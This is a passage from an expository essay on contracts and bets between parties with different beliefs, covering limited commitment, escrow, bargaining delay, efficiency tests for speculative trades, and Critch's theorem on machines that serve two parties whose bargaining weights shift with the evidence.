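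Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, worked out the general rule. Each possible pattern of harvests has a range of weight ratios at which everybody stays. While the current ratio lies within that range it does not change, and otherwise it moves to the nearest edge. *Risk sharing with limited commitment*, an online tutorial on computing such agreements, gives the same rule as a sum:

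Mᵢ(t) = Mᵢ(t − 1) + μᵢ(t).

Here Mᵢ(t) is party i's weight at date t. The term μᵢ(t) is zero if the party would stay anyway, and otherwise it is just large enough to make staying as good as leaving. When Ligon and colleagues tested the model on data from three Indian villages, it fully explained how households' consumption responded to their incomes over time but failed to explain how consumption differed across households.

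Grace and Hugo agree about the odds. When parties have different priors, their weights also move according to how well each of them predicted the evidence. In both cases the constraint binds on whoever owes the other, which is the farmer with the good harvest or whichever of Alice and Bob lost the bet.

### Changes that both want and changes that one can force

A contract is renegotiation-proof if there is no stage at which both parties would gain by replacing it. Such a contract can still fail to be self-enforcing, because one party may gain by breaking it. *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1992) describes a seller who must spend 1.2 on making a good before anyone knows whether the buyer will value it at 1 or at 2. The two values are equally likely, and a fixed price of 1.4 would cover the seller's costs. If the value turns out to be 1, no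 other price would be better for both parties, because any cut that helps the buyer hurts the seller. But the buyer would lose 0.4 by going ahead, and will block the sale if possible. If blocked sales fall through, the seller expects to receive only 0.7 and does not make the good.

Prices of 0.9 for the low value and 1.7 for the high one would solve this problem, since the buyer would gain either way and the seller would expect 1.3. But a court cannot observe the value, so the contract has to make the parties reveal it. Rubinstein and Wolinsky first describe a procedure in which each party can challenge the other's claims, and some challenges end with no sale. The threat of losing the sale keeps the parties honest, but the procedure is not renegotiation-proof, because both would rather trade than waste the good. If the contract must always end in a sale, only a fixed price will work.

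Rubinstein and Wolinsky get around this problem by using delay as a punishment. If it takes a while to negotiate a new deal, the contract can punish a false claim with a delay of about the same length, which would be over by the time the parties had agreed to skip it. They proved that this makes a wide range of price rules possible again, including ones where the price rises with the buyer's value for the good.

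The bet on the cake is renegotiation-proof, because it is ex ante Pareto optimal and both parties see the colour. It is not self-enforcing if Bob can lock the door. He and Alice might try to deter this by telling the robot to throw the cake away if anyone locks the door. But if Bob locked it anyway, both would want to cancel the instruction, and Bob knows this in advance.

### What the loser's power costs

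Let d be the utility that the loser can secure after seeing the colour of the cake, by locking the door or otherwise. d is 20 if Bob can force an equal split and 0 if he is powerless. A self-enforcing deal has to give the loser at least d.

It should not give the loser more than that. With a red cake, the robot can give Alice 30 and Bob nothing, give them 20 each, or choose between these by lottery, so each unit of utility Bob gains takes half a unit from Alice. On the day of signing, Bob thinks a red cake is 10% likely, so an extra unit in that event is worth 0.1 to him. Alice thinks it is 90% likely, so losing half a unit in that event lowers her expected utility by 0.45. The same reasoning applies to a green cake, with the roles reversed. The best self-enforcing deal therefore splits the cake equally with probability d/20 and otherwise gives it all to the winner. The robot has to run the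 lottery and hand over the cake in a single step, or the loser could wait for the draw and lock the door only if it went badly.

The loser then expects d and the winner expects

(d/20) × 20 + (1 − d/20) × 30 = 30 − d/2.

Before the cake arrives, each party thinks it has a 90% chance of being the winner, and so expects

0.9 × (30 − d/2) + 0.1 × d = 27 − 0.35d.

| Loser can secure (d) | Chance of an equal split | Winner expects | Loser expects | Each expects beforehand |
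|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| 5 | 25% | 27.5 | 5 | 25.25 |
| 10 | 50% | 25 | 10 | 23.5 |
| 15 | 75% | 22.5 | 15 | 21.75 |
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The gain from betting, compared with an equal split, falls steadily from 7 to zero as the value d that the loser can secure rises. If each party puts its own probability of winning at p, and p is above two-thirds, the gain is (30p − 20) × (1 − d/20). A loser who can secure half the value of an equal split therefore removes half of the gain, even when the disagreement is milder.

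The loser's bargaining weight has to rise by the same 0.35. In the original bet, Alice's utility from a red cake has weight 0.9 and Bob's has weight 0.1. If Bob's weight rises to 0.45, an equal split contributes 0.9 × 20 + 0.45 × 20 = 27 to the weighted sum, the same as giving Alice the whole cake. The robot can then mix the two options in whatever proportion keeps Bob in the agreement. With any smaller increase, giving Alice the whole cake would still produce a higher weighted sum.

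### Deposits and payment in advance

Alice and Bob could protect their bet with an escrow, in which each leaves something worth at least d with a neighbour. The neighbour would return the deposits after the robot had divided the cake, but would keep the deposit of anyone who locked the door. *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov, 2026) analyses how escrow affects insurance. In its numerical example, a person earns 2 or 1 in each period with equal probability, and an insurer would like to guarantee 1.5 every period. After a good period the person owes 0.5, but can keep the money and go without insurance from then on. Keeping the money is worth 26.638 to the person and paying is worth 26.625, so the person keeps it and full insurance is impossible.

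If the person has already put an amount f in escrow, they can consume only 2 − f in the period when they leave. Karaivanov proves that a large enough deposit makes full insurance possible and that a smaller one still improves the insurance. In this example, Karaivanov's condition requires a deposit of only about 0.018 because the temptation to leave is small.

Escrow does not help if the insurer cannot see what the person earns. Someone who earned 2 can claim to have earned 1 and collect a payout without breaking the contract. The deposit is the same whatever the person reports, so it does not discourage the lie. For people who can both lie and leave, Karaivanov proves that any contract that makes honesty worthwhile already removes the temptation to withhold a payment, so a deposit still adds nothing. Escrow could therefore protect a bet on the published result of a drug trial, but not a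 bet on evidence that one party can hide.

In Karaivanov's model, a person who makes a deposit either gets it back or has it counted towards what they owe, and bears no other cost. In practice, money in escrow may earn less than it would elsewhere. The investor who bet on the drug trial would have to deposit the whole $100 million until the result came in. If the trial took two years and the money could have earned an extra 5% a year, the deposit would cost about $10 million, most of the $12 million the investor expected to gain from the bet.

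Savings can also reduce the need for households to make payments before they know their incomes, an arrangement that Gauthier, Poitevin and González had introduced earlier. *Mutual Insurance, Individual Savings and Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2000) studies households that insure one another informally and can also store goods. With storage, households use such payments only in the first period. Better storage can leave them better or worse off.

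A party that doubts whether a later payment will arrive can also ask for money up front. Sun (2026), in *The Screening Cost of Liquidity*, models a buyer who pays a supplier partly in advance and partly according to a later measure of quality. The advance spares the supplier some expensive borrowing, but it is worth the same to every supplier. The later payment is worth more to good suppliers, so it helps the buyer tell them apart from the others. In one version with moderately costly credit, the best contract advances 27% of the money the supplier needs. If the buyer might escape the later payment through renegotiation, the best advance rises with the probability of escape. When escape is certain, the best contract consists only of an advance.

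Sun's parties have different information but the same priors. A similar shift would eliminate the bet between the laboratory and the investor, because money paid before the trial cannot depend on its result. If the investor can escape the promise with probability λ, the promise's value to the laboratory and its cost to the investor fall in the same proportion, so their maximum joint gain falls from $24 million to $24 million × (1 − λ). They could make up for this with a larger promise, but that would give the investor a stronger reason to escape it.

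### Why optimists wait

Parties who cannot rely on a contingent agreement can wait for the evidence and bargain afterwards. Many economists have blamed strikes and other costly delays on excessive optimism. If each side expects to get 80% tomorrow, there may be no division today that satisfies both. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, argues that optimism causes delay only if the parties also expect to learn.

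Iris and Jonas are dividing a legacy. Each month a mediator picks one of them to propose a division. If the other accepts, the bargaining ends. Otherwise they wait another month, which reduces the value of any settlement by the factor δ. Whoever makes the proposal has an advantage, so each person's bargaining power depends on how often the mediator will pick them. They have no private information, but their priors differ. Each thinks the mediator will pick them 80% of the time. Yildiz measures their joint optimism, y, as the sum of these two probabilities minus 1, which here is 0.6.

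Suppose first that neither will ever change their mind and that δ is 0.9. If next month were their last chance, whoever the mediator picked could take everything. Each would expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from waiting, which makes 1.44 in total, and they could not settle today. Without a last month, the proposer cannot take everything, because the other would refuse any offer worth less than waiting. The advantage of proposing is only what remains of the legacy after allowing for what both expect from waiting. Under Yildiz's equations, if optimism never changes, the two people's expectations for next month add up to

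(1 + y)/(1 + δy).

This comes to 1.04 for Iris and Jonas, worth 0.94 today. That is less than the whole legacy, so they settle immediately. They would do so at any level of optimism, because δ(1 + y) is always less than 1 + δy.

Learning changes the calculation because Iris and Jonas each now expect the mediator's choices to support their own view, after which the other should accept their terms. Suppose each prior carries the weight of ten earlier observations. After t months in which the mediator has picked Iris m times, Iris puts her chance of being picked next at (8 + m)/(10 + t), and Jonas puts it at (2 + m)/(10 + t). Their optimism is therefore 6/(10 + t), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly, whoever the mediator picks.

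Yildiz proved that there is a single date before which they will never agree and at which they will always agree, and that both of them know this date from the start. They settle when learning has become so slow that another month of it is not worth the wait. If n is the number of observations behind each prior and Δ is n times the initial optimism (so that Δ is 6 here), the date is no later than

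½ × [√(1 + 4Δδ/(1 − δ)) − 1] − n,

or immediately if this is negative. Yildiz also gives a lower bound, which comes from a cubic inequality. For two people who each start at 80%, the bounds give the following results.

| Observations behind each prior | δ per month | Month of settlement | Value lost by waiting | Month when optimism becomes negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 10 to 13 | 10–12% | 584 |
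| 10 | 0.999 | 63 to 66 | about 6% | 5,984 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | none | 5,840 |

Firmer priors prolong the disagreement but remove the delay, because neither person has much hope of changing the other's mind. With weaker priors and a δ of 0.99, Iris and Jonas settle after about a year, when their probabilities still add up to more than 1.25. Their optimism takes more than 48 years to become negligible, meaning that it could no longer cause a delay under any pattern of learning. Yildiz proved in general that the settlement date is less than the square root of the date at which optimism becomes negligible. The delay grows without limit as people become more patient and δ approaches 1, but the share of the value they lose approaches zero.

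A version in continuous time gives similar results. Suppose both people discount the future at 5% a year and start with an optimism of 0.6. If their optimism takes two years to halve, they will wait between ten months and three years before settling. If it takes 12 years or more, they will settle at once.

The delay here is certain, and it wastes value even by the parties' own beliefs. In most other models of delay, one party has private information and holds out to show its strength, so there is always some chance of an immediate deal. The exact date of the deal depends on special assumptions, chiefly that both parties hold their priors equally firmly. Yildiz cites work by Farber and Bazerman showing that optimism cannot explain the pattern of delays in certain labour negotiations that go to arbitration.

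Yildiz's players can offer each other only fixed divisions. Parties who can sign a contingent agreement have less need to wait, because they can start work at once and let later payments depend on who turns out to be right. The laboratory and the investor did this with their $100 million promise. If the loser could easily escape the promise, both parties would have more reason to delay the sale until after the trial.

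### Expecting the evidence to persuade the other side

Bayes' rule implies that each party expects to persuade the other, regardless of the details of Yildiz's model. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved in *Information Validates the Prior* that, under standard conditions, a person expects more informative evidence to bring the average belief of someone with a different prior closer to their own.

In the drug trial, the investor's probability that the drug works will rise from 40% to 67% after a pass and drop to 9% after a failure. The laboratory puts the chance of a pass at 78%, so it expects the investor to end up, on average, at

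0.78 × 67% + 0.22 × 9% = 54%.

The investor puts the chance of a pass at only 54%. A pass would raise the laboratory's estimate from 80% to 92% and a failure would lower it to 36%, so the investor expects that estimate to fall to about 67% on average. Neither party expects its own estimate to change on average. With a perfect trial, the laboratory would expect the investor's estimate to rise to 80% on average, and the investor would expect the laboratory's to fall to 40%.

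Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether people think this way. They recruited about 600 Americans online and asked them about 12 factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair. In the main test, 202 participants first gave their own probability that a statement was true. They then learned the probability given by a group of earlier participants, and predicted that group's average answer after each member had received a hint. Participants knew whether the hints were right 65% or 90% of the time, but did not see them. An accurate prediction could help them win a $10 bonus.

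When participants and the earlier group had started within five percentage points of each other, participants expected little or no change, as the theory predicts. When the two had started further apart, participants expected the gap to narrow by an average of 12 points with the weaker hints and 17 points with the stronger ones. They were right to expect the gap to narrow, but the quality of the evidence should have mattered much more. Someone at 20% who used Bayes' rule would expect the gap with a group at 70% to narrow by 4 points with the weaker hints and 30 points with the stronger ones. Participants expected the stronger hints to narrow the gap clearly more than the weaker ones only when the two sides had started more than 40 points apart. On politically charged statements, they expected both kinds of hint to have the same effect.

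Agranov and Detkova traced this mainly to beliefs about how people respond to a particular hint. Another 198 participants saw the hint that an earlier participant had received and predicted that person's new answer. Where Bayes' rule implied a difference of 10 points between two answers, people's own answers differed by about 6 points and the predicted answers by about 4. Among people who had claimed to be certain, the median probability fell from 100% to 80% after a hint that contradicted them, although Bayes' rule allows no change from complete certainty.

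The experiment supports the assumption that people expect evidence to persuade others to agree with them, but it does not show that such expectations delay agreements, because the participants had nothing to bargain over. If negotiators are as insensitive to the quality of evidence as the participants were, they may hold out for a small, inconclusive trial almost as readily as for a decisive one.

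## 2014: Whether an agreement that amounts to a bet is efficient

When Alice and Bob scrap their bet on the colour of the cake and take half each, each loses 7 units of expected utility by their own prior. This loss matters only if the bet should be valued by their own priors, and several economists argued after the financial crisis of 2007–2008 that it should not.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades that have the same mathematics. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas and the other has the opposite preference, so they swap a banana for an apple. In the second, two people each have a dollar. One thinks the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year is two-thirds and the other thinks it is one-third, so they bet their dollars on it. Both people expect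 to gain in each trade. But an onlooker has no reason to change anyone's taste in fruit, whereas at least one of the people betting on oil must have the probability wrong.

This argument depends on what a probability is. If scientists could measure the probability of any event, people who disagreed would only have to look it up. If a probability were just a way of summarising someone's choices, it couldn't be wrong, just as a taste for apples can't be wrong. Gilboa and colleagues think that many economic forecasts fall between these two cases. Nobody can measure the chance of a war next year, but people give one another reasons to raise or lower their estimates.

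### The no-betting test

Suppose the parties could replace an arrangement g with another arrangement f. A party is involved in the change if f and g would give that party different utilities in at least one state of the world. f no-betting-Pareto-dominates g if every involved party prefers f by their own probabilities, and if there is also at least one probability distribution p₀ for which

Σₛ p₀(s) × uᵢ(f(s)) > Σₛ p₀(s) × uᵢ(g(s)) for every involved party i.

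So the parties must all want the change, and there must also be some belief that would lead them all to want it if they shared it. None of them needs to hold that belief.

Let p be a shared probability that the cake is red. Alice and Bob each prefer the bet to an equal split only if their own chance of winning is above two-thirds, so Alice needs p above two-thirds and Bob needs it below one-third. No probability meets both requirements, so the bet fails. The result depends on what the bet replaces, though. If Alice and Bob would otherwise get no cake, both would want the bet at any p strictly between 0 and 1, and it would pass.

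People can also agree on a procedure for opposite reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all accept a two-thirds voting rule, because each side expects more than two-thirds of voters to agree with it.

The test still allows people with different beliefs to share risks. The investor in the drug promised the laboratory $100 million if the trial succeeded, in return for $66 million off the price. If both care only about expected money, the laboratory gains when the probability of success is above 66% and the investor gains when it is below 66%, so the deal is a bet and fails the test. But if a failed trial would leave the investor short of money, each dollar might be worth twice as much to the investor after a failure as after a success. The discount would then work as insurance, and the investor would gain at any probability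 up to about 79%. Both parties would gain under any shared belief between 66% and 79%, so the same contract would pass the test.

Gilboa and colleagues proved that one can check whether a shared belief exists without searching for it. It exists exactly when, for every weighting of the involved parties, their weighted average utility is higher under f than under g in at least one state. If Alice and Bob have equal weights, their average utility is 15 under the bet and 20 under the equal split, whatever the colour of the cake. The bet therefore fails, since a single weighting under which no state favours the bet is enough to rule out a shared belief.

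They also proved a result about trades of money between people who do not enjoy risk. If the parties want a trade that fails the test, a bookmaker who knows only their utilities and that they want this trade can design a bet that at least two of them would accept from any riskless position. For example, anyone who sees Alice and Bob choose their bet over an equal split can infer that Alice's probability for red is above two-thirds and Bob's is below one-third. A bookmaker could offer each of them a small even-money bet on their favoured colour and charge each a fee of a third of the stake. The loser's stake would pay the winner, and the bookmaker would keep both fees.

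### Two meanings of efficiency

An outsider who uses the same probability for both Alice and Bob will see their renegotiation as a gain of 10, because total utility is 30 under the bet and 40 under the split, whatever the colour of the cake. Alice's and Bob's expected utilities from the bet add up to 54 only because each expects to win a cake that only one of them can win. The bet is efficient in the sense of being ex ante Pareto optimal, but inefficient in that the split gives a higher total under any shared belief.

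The outsider's total treats a unit of Alice's utility as equal to a unit of Bob's. Their choices don't establish this, though it seems natural because they put the same numbers on cake. If Alice's utility counted three times as much as Bob's, the total under the bet would be 90 if the cake were red and 30 if it were green, while the total under the split would be 80 either way. The bet would then have the higher expected total if the probability of red were above five-sixths, which is true under Alice's prior but not under Bob's.

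Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, develop the outsider's calculation into a general criterion. In their main example, two economists bet $100 on the filling of a pillow. Each is 90% sure of winning, but they have to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and the winner must pay $50 for a new one. Each expects to gain $35, yet together they are certain to lose $50. One arrangement is belief-neutral superior to another if it gives a higher weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities under each party's beliefs and under every mixture of those beliefs. With equal weights, leaving the pillow alone is superior to betting on it, and splitting the cake is superior to betting on its colour.

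Brunnermeier and colleagues also have a version that does not compare one person's utility with another's. An arrangement is belief-neutral Pareto inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would help at least one person and hurt nobody. Under Alice's prior, the cake bet is worth 27 to her and only 3 to Bob. If the robot instead ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise split it, the arrangement would be worth 27 to her and 6 to Bob. Under Bob's prior, the same lottery with Alice and Bob swapped improves on the bet, and for every belief in between, some alternative also does.

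However, the alternative depends on whose belief the planner uses. Bob expects 27 from the bet and would not exchange it for a lottery worth 6. Gilboa and colleagues call an arrangement dominated only if the parties themselves prefer some single alternative, so by their definition neither the bet nor the equal split dominates the other. Brunnermeier and colleagues disregard the parties' own preferences because they assume the planner knows some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. They explicitly set aside differences in priors, so their argument is stronger when one party has misread the evidence than when the parties began with different priors.

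### Where the rival tests part

In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) propose a stricter test, unanimity Pareto dominance. Each party must believe that the deal is good for all the others too. Alice thinks the bet is worth 3 to Bob, who could have had 20, so she believes she is exploiting his mistake. In one of their examples, an entrepreneur is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed, and will work 16 hours a day for three years in return for half the profit. The investor puts the chance at 30% and is glad to fund her, but would advise his own daughter against running a start-up on those terms. The deal passes the no-betting test, because both would want it if he shared her optimism, but it fails the unanimity test.

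Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, also searches for a shared belief, but requires that if the parties agree on the probability of an event, the shared belief must give that event the same probability.

Suppose a bakery sponsors Alice and Bob's bet. If the cake is blue, the bakery will send another, so that each gets a whole cake. Both think blue is 10% likely. Alice gives red 80% and green 10%, and Bob does the reverse, so each still expects 27 from the bet. The sponsored bet passes the no-betting test, because if both thought blue was 50% likely and red and green 25% each, each would expect 22.5, which is more than an equal split would give them. It fails Qu's test, because with blue fixed at 10% their expected total is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 60 = 33, and they cannot both get more than 20 out of 33.

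The table compares each deal with the parties' position without it. The comparison for the drug assumes that a dollar is worth the same to both parties after a pass.

| Deal | No-betting test | Qu's test | Unanimity test | Equal-weight total, under every mixture of the parties' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the cake | Fails | Fails | Fails | Lower |
| Sponsored bet on the cake | Passes | Fails | Fails | Lower |
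| Drug promise, if the investor would be short of money after a failure | Passes | Passes | Fails | Higher |

The drug promise fails the unanimity test because, under the investor's prior, the laboratory loses $12 million on average. The promise raises the total because, after a failure, the laboratory is $66 million worse off and the investor has that money when it is worth twice as much.

Gilboa and colleagues allow the shared belief to contradict what the parties agree on because, if one party must be wrong, all of them may be. Qu replies that the case for interfering rests on conflicting beliefs, so it does not extend to events on which the parties agree. People could also get a bet past the no-betting test by adding a large enough prize for an event they consider impossible. The sponsored bet, for example, would pass even if Alice and Bob were both certain that the cake would not be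 blue. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that one must take care in listing the possible states.

The no-betting test is easier to apply than the other tests, which also require a regulator to know the parties' beliefs. It requires knowing only their utilities and that they want the deal. Parties might try to evade it by reaching a bet in stages, since two changes that pass separately can add up to one that fails. Gayer and colleagues proved that this cannot work if the parties start from a riskless position and each stage only redistributes what they have.

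Replacing exact probabilities with ranges does not remove the difficulty. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians can support a reform for conflicting reasons even if they have the same set of probabilities.

### The case for allowing bets

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why the state should stop two adults who know that they disagree, want to bet and will harm nobody else. Duffie also points out that we cannot tell from people's choices whether they differ in beliefs or in tastes. Suppose Alice and Bob agreed that red and green were equally likely, but Alice got 1.8 times the usual utility from a red cake and 0.2 times from a green one, and Bob the reverse. Each would still expect 0.5 × 1.8 × 30 = 27 from the bet and 20 from the split. They would make the same choices as before, but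 their deal would now resemble the swap of apples and bananas.

The two cases differ once the cake arrives. Suppose it is red. If Alice and Bob differ in tastes, giving it all to Alice produces a total utility of 54, and splitting it produces 36 + 4 = 40. If they differ only in beliefs, Bob enjoys red cake as much as Alice does, so giving it all to Alice produces 30 and splitting it produces 40. Gayer and colleagues use this kind of difference to defend treating beliefs and tastes separately, because people's utilities still matter after the evidence arrives but their old probabilities do not. Still, a regulator who saw only what Alice and Bob chose beforehand could not tell whether they differed in tastes or in beliefs.

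Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, raise a different objection. They consider a regulator who must approve or ban each trade that all its participants want, and they propose three conditions:

- **Same beliefs:** the regulator approves any trade among people with identical beliefs.
- **Merging:** if the regulator approves several unrelated trades, each among people with identical beliefs, it also approves them as a package.
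- **Separating:** if the regulator approves a package of two unrelated trades, it also approves either trade alone.

They proved that the only policy that meets all three conditions is laissez-faire, under which the regulator approves everything.

The proof adds other people to the bet. Suppose Alice and Bob start with half a cake each. Kira shares Alice's prior, and will have five cakes if Alice and Bob's cake is red but only a quarter of a cake if it is green. Liam shares Bob's prior and is in the opposite position. If Kira and Liam have logarithmic utility, Kira will agree to give Alice half a cake if the colour is red in return for half a cake if it is green, because she would need the extra cake much more if the colour is green. Liam will make the opposite deal with Bob. The two people in each deal have the same beliefs, so the regulator approves both deals, and must then approve them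 as a package. But the package leaves all four people where they would be if Alice had bet with Bob and Kira had traded with Liam. By the separating condition, the regulator must therefore approve Alice and Bob's bet.

A defender of the no-betting test would reject the merging condition because the package can fail the test even though each deal passes. The package fails because no single belief could make both Alice and Bob want their parts of it. Crès and Tvede describe a case that seems to support this objection. Two people must each decide whether to take a pill, and the wrong choice will kill them. One is sure that both should take it, and the other is sure that neither should. A regulator who meets only one of them cannot tell whether that person is mistaken, but a regulator who meets both knows that one of them will die. Crès and Tvede respond that no single probability that God exists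 could justify both religious observance and its absence, and that regulating on such grounds would be intrusive.

The regulator could avoid the problem by judging each deal separately. But then Alice could bet through Kira but not with Bob, although everyone would end up with the same amount of cake either way. Crès and Tvede regard who trades with whom as arbitrary bookkeeping, and show that a further condition meant to make it irrelevant leads back to laissez-faire. It does matter, though, if the loser may refuse to hand over the cake. When the cake is red, Bob has to give Alice everything he has, while Kira would have to give her only half a cake out of five.

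### Enforcing the deal against its loser

Suppose the cake is red and Bob asks a court to release him from the bet. If consent justifies the deal, as Duffie's objection suggests, the court should refuse, because Bob knew when he agreed to the bet that he might lose.

The no-betting test does not help Bob either. A regulator could have used it to stop him from signing, but replacing the bet with a split would now hurt Alice, so the split does not dominate the bet. Gilboa and colleagues note that their test gives no reason to undo an efficient bet that the parties have already made, even before the evidence arrives. They imagine regulators checking large financial deals in advance or in later audits, and think the case for such checks is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds.

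The belief-neutral Pareto criterion counted against the bet beforehand. Once everyone knows that the cake is red, it no longer does, because any change that helps Bob hurts Alice. Only the equal-weight total still favours a split, and it would do so just as much if Alice had bought the cake in a shop. It is therefore an argument for sharing cakes equally, not a special reason to cancel bets.

Opponents of such bets therefore have a better case for announcing beforehand that courts will not enforce them than for letting courts release losers one by one. If Alice and Bob knew this in advance, they would agree to an equal split from the start, and neither would rely on a promise that a court might later cancel.

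A court that cancels a bet must also undo the other side of it. If the drug passes its trial and the court cancels only the $100 million promise, the investor keeps the $66 million discount without giving anything in return. If the court instead restores the original flat price, the laboratory loses $34 million and the investor gains the same amount. When a dollar is worth the same to both, the total does not change, so even an outsider who would reopen the cake bet to gain 10 would gain nothing by reopening this one.

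## 2017–2018: Optimal joint policies favour whoever predicted better

The bet on the cake ends once somebody eats it, but parties who share a company, a treaty or a machine face decisions for years and keep learning. They can hardly write separate terms for every sequence of observations they might make. It would be simpler to agree on how much each party's interests count and let a manager or a machine use that to make each decision.

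Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the classic argument for doing this with fixed weights. Suppose that everyone in a group ranks options by expected utility, that the group does so too, using the same probabilities, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. The group must then maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For two members the sum is

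w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are their utilities, and the weights w₁ and w₂ stay the same whatever the group learns.

*Consistent updating of social welfare functions* (Hayashi, 2011) describes a later result by Hammond that derives the same sum from different premises. A group must maximise this sum if its choices follow unanimous preferences, keep to earlier plans and do not depend on events that can no longer happen. With different priors, these requirements conflict. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to an equal split, and keeping to the bet means giving Alice all of a red cake. But they enjoy red and green cakes equally, so if the division cannot depend on the colour that did not turn up, there is no reason to divide a red cake differently from a green one.

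### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved a theorem describing optimal plans when the parties' priors differ, and Critch and Russell gave a second version of it. They consider a machine that acts for two parties over a fixed number of steps. At each step it receives an observation and then takes an action. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action after every history h, the observations and actions so far.

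Each party has its own model of the machine's situation, called a partially observable Markov decision process. The model contains the possible states of the world, the probability that an action will turn one state into another, the probability of each observation in each state, and the party's utility for every complete sequence of states. The two models need to share only the number of steps and the possible actions and observations.

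According to the theorem, a policy is ex ante Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative, such that after every history h the machine chooses the action a that maximises

w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂[U₂ | h, a].

Here w₁ is the first party's bargaining weight at signing. P₁(h) is the probability that the first party's prior assigned to the observations in h, taking the machine's actions as given. E₁[U₁ | h, a] is the utility that the first party expects, under its own posterior, if the machine takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The second party's symbols are defined the same way.

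The machine therefore never merges the two sets of beliefs. It uses Alice's to estimate what an action will do for Alice, and Bob's to estimate what it will do for Bob. After history h, the ratio of their weights is

(w₁ / w₂) × (P₁(h) / P₂(h)),

which is the starting ratio multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the parties share a prior, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the weights never move, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

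### The proof

Plot every policy as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility by her prior on one axis and Bob's by his on the other. The machine can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies for good, so it can reach every point on the line between them. The achievable points therefore form a convex set, in this case a polygon. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on its upper right edge, where one can draw a straight line that touches the polygon without cutting into it. The slope of that line fixes a pair of weights for which the policy maximises

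w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂].

Suppose a single decision maker believes that somebody tossed a coin before the start and hid the result. With probability w₁ it landed heads, in which case the world works as Alice thinks and only Alice's utility counts. With probability w₂ it landed tails, in which case the world works as Bob thinks and only Bob's utility counts. For any policy, this decision maker's expected utility is the weighted sum above. Finding an optimal policy for two parties who disagree is therefore the same problem as finding one for a single agent who doesn't know how the coin landed.

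A single agent can choose the best action after each history without considering histories that did not occur. By Bayes' rule, its probability for heads after history h is

w₁P₁(h) / (w₁P₁(h) + w₂P₂(h)),

and its probability for tails has the same denominator, with w₂P₂(h) on top. Multiplying each party's conditional expected utility by the matching probability, and dropping the common denominator, gives the expression in the theorem.

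Conversely, maximising the weighted sum guarantees Pareto optimality only when both weights are positive. If Bob's weight is zero, a policy can maximise the sum while wasting things that Bob wants and Alice does not.

Nobody has to believe in the coin, which Critch calls a fiction that ties facts to values because one toss settles both how the world works and whose utility ought to count. Critch also speculates that a person torn between several such outlooks, acting roughly as the theorem requires, might experience the shift in weights as discovering the answer to a moral question.

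### Why fixed weights cannot reproduce the bet

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice assigned this a prior probability of 0.9 and Bob assigned it 0.1, so their weights become 9:1. If Alice's weight is A and Bob's is B, giving her the whole cake adds 30A to the sum and halving it adds 20A + 20B, so she gets all of it if her weight is more than twice his. If the cake is green, the weights become 1:9 and Bob gets all of it.

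The bet is optimal whenever neither party's starting weight is more than 4.5 times the other's.

| Alice's starting weight divided by Bob's | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 18 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| 4.5 to 18 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| 2/9 to 4.5 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 1/18 to 2/9 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
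| Less than 1/18 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

Critch and Russell compare this with a robot that updates each party's expectations but keeps Alice's weight fixed at r and Bob's at 1 − r. If r is less than one-third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour, and Alice expects nothing. If r is between one-third and two-thirds, it always halves the cake, and each expects 20. If r is more than two-thirds, it always gives Alice the whole cake.

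A robot that is indifferent between two divisions could use the cake's colour to choose between them. At r = 1/3, it is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob. It could halve a red cake and give Bob all of a green one, which is worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob and is one of the optimal policies in the table. But Alice never gets more than half a cake at this weight, so she cannot expect more than 20. Bob likewise cannot expect more than 20 at r = 2/3. However the robot breaks ties, no fixed weight lets both parties expect more than 20, let alone 27.

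The theorem does not determine which starting weights the parties should choose. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob can be Pareto optimal, as the top row of the table shows, and Critch accepts that nobody would expect two nations to agree to such a machine. Even after the parties choose weights, they may still have to choose between policies. If Alice starts with exactly 4.5 times Bob's weight, the policies worth (29, 18) and (27, 27) tie, and so does every lottery between them. If Bob could get 20 without Alice, he would accept only a lottery with at least a two-ninths chance of the second policy.

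### An early loss carries over

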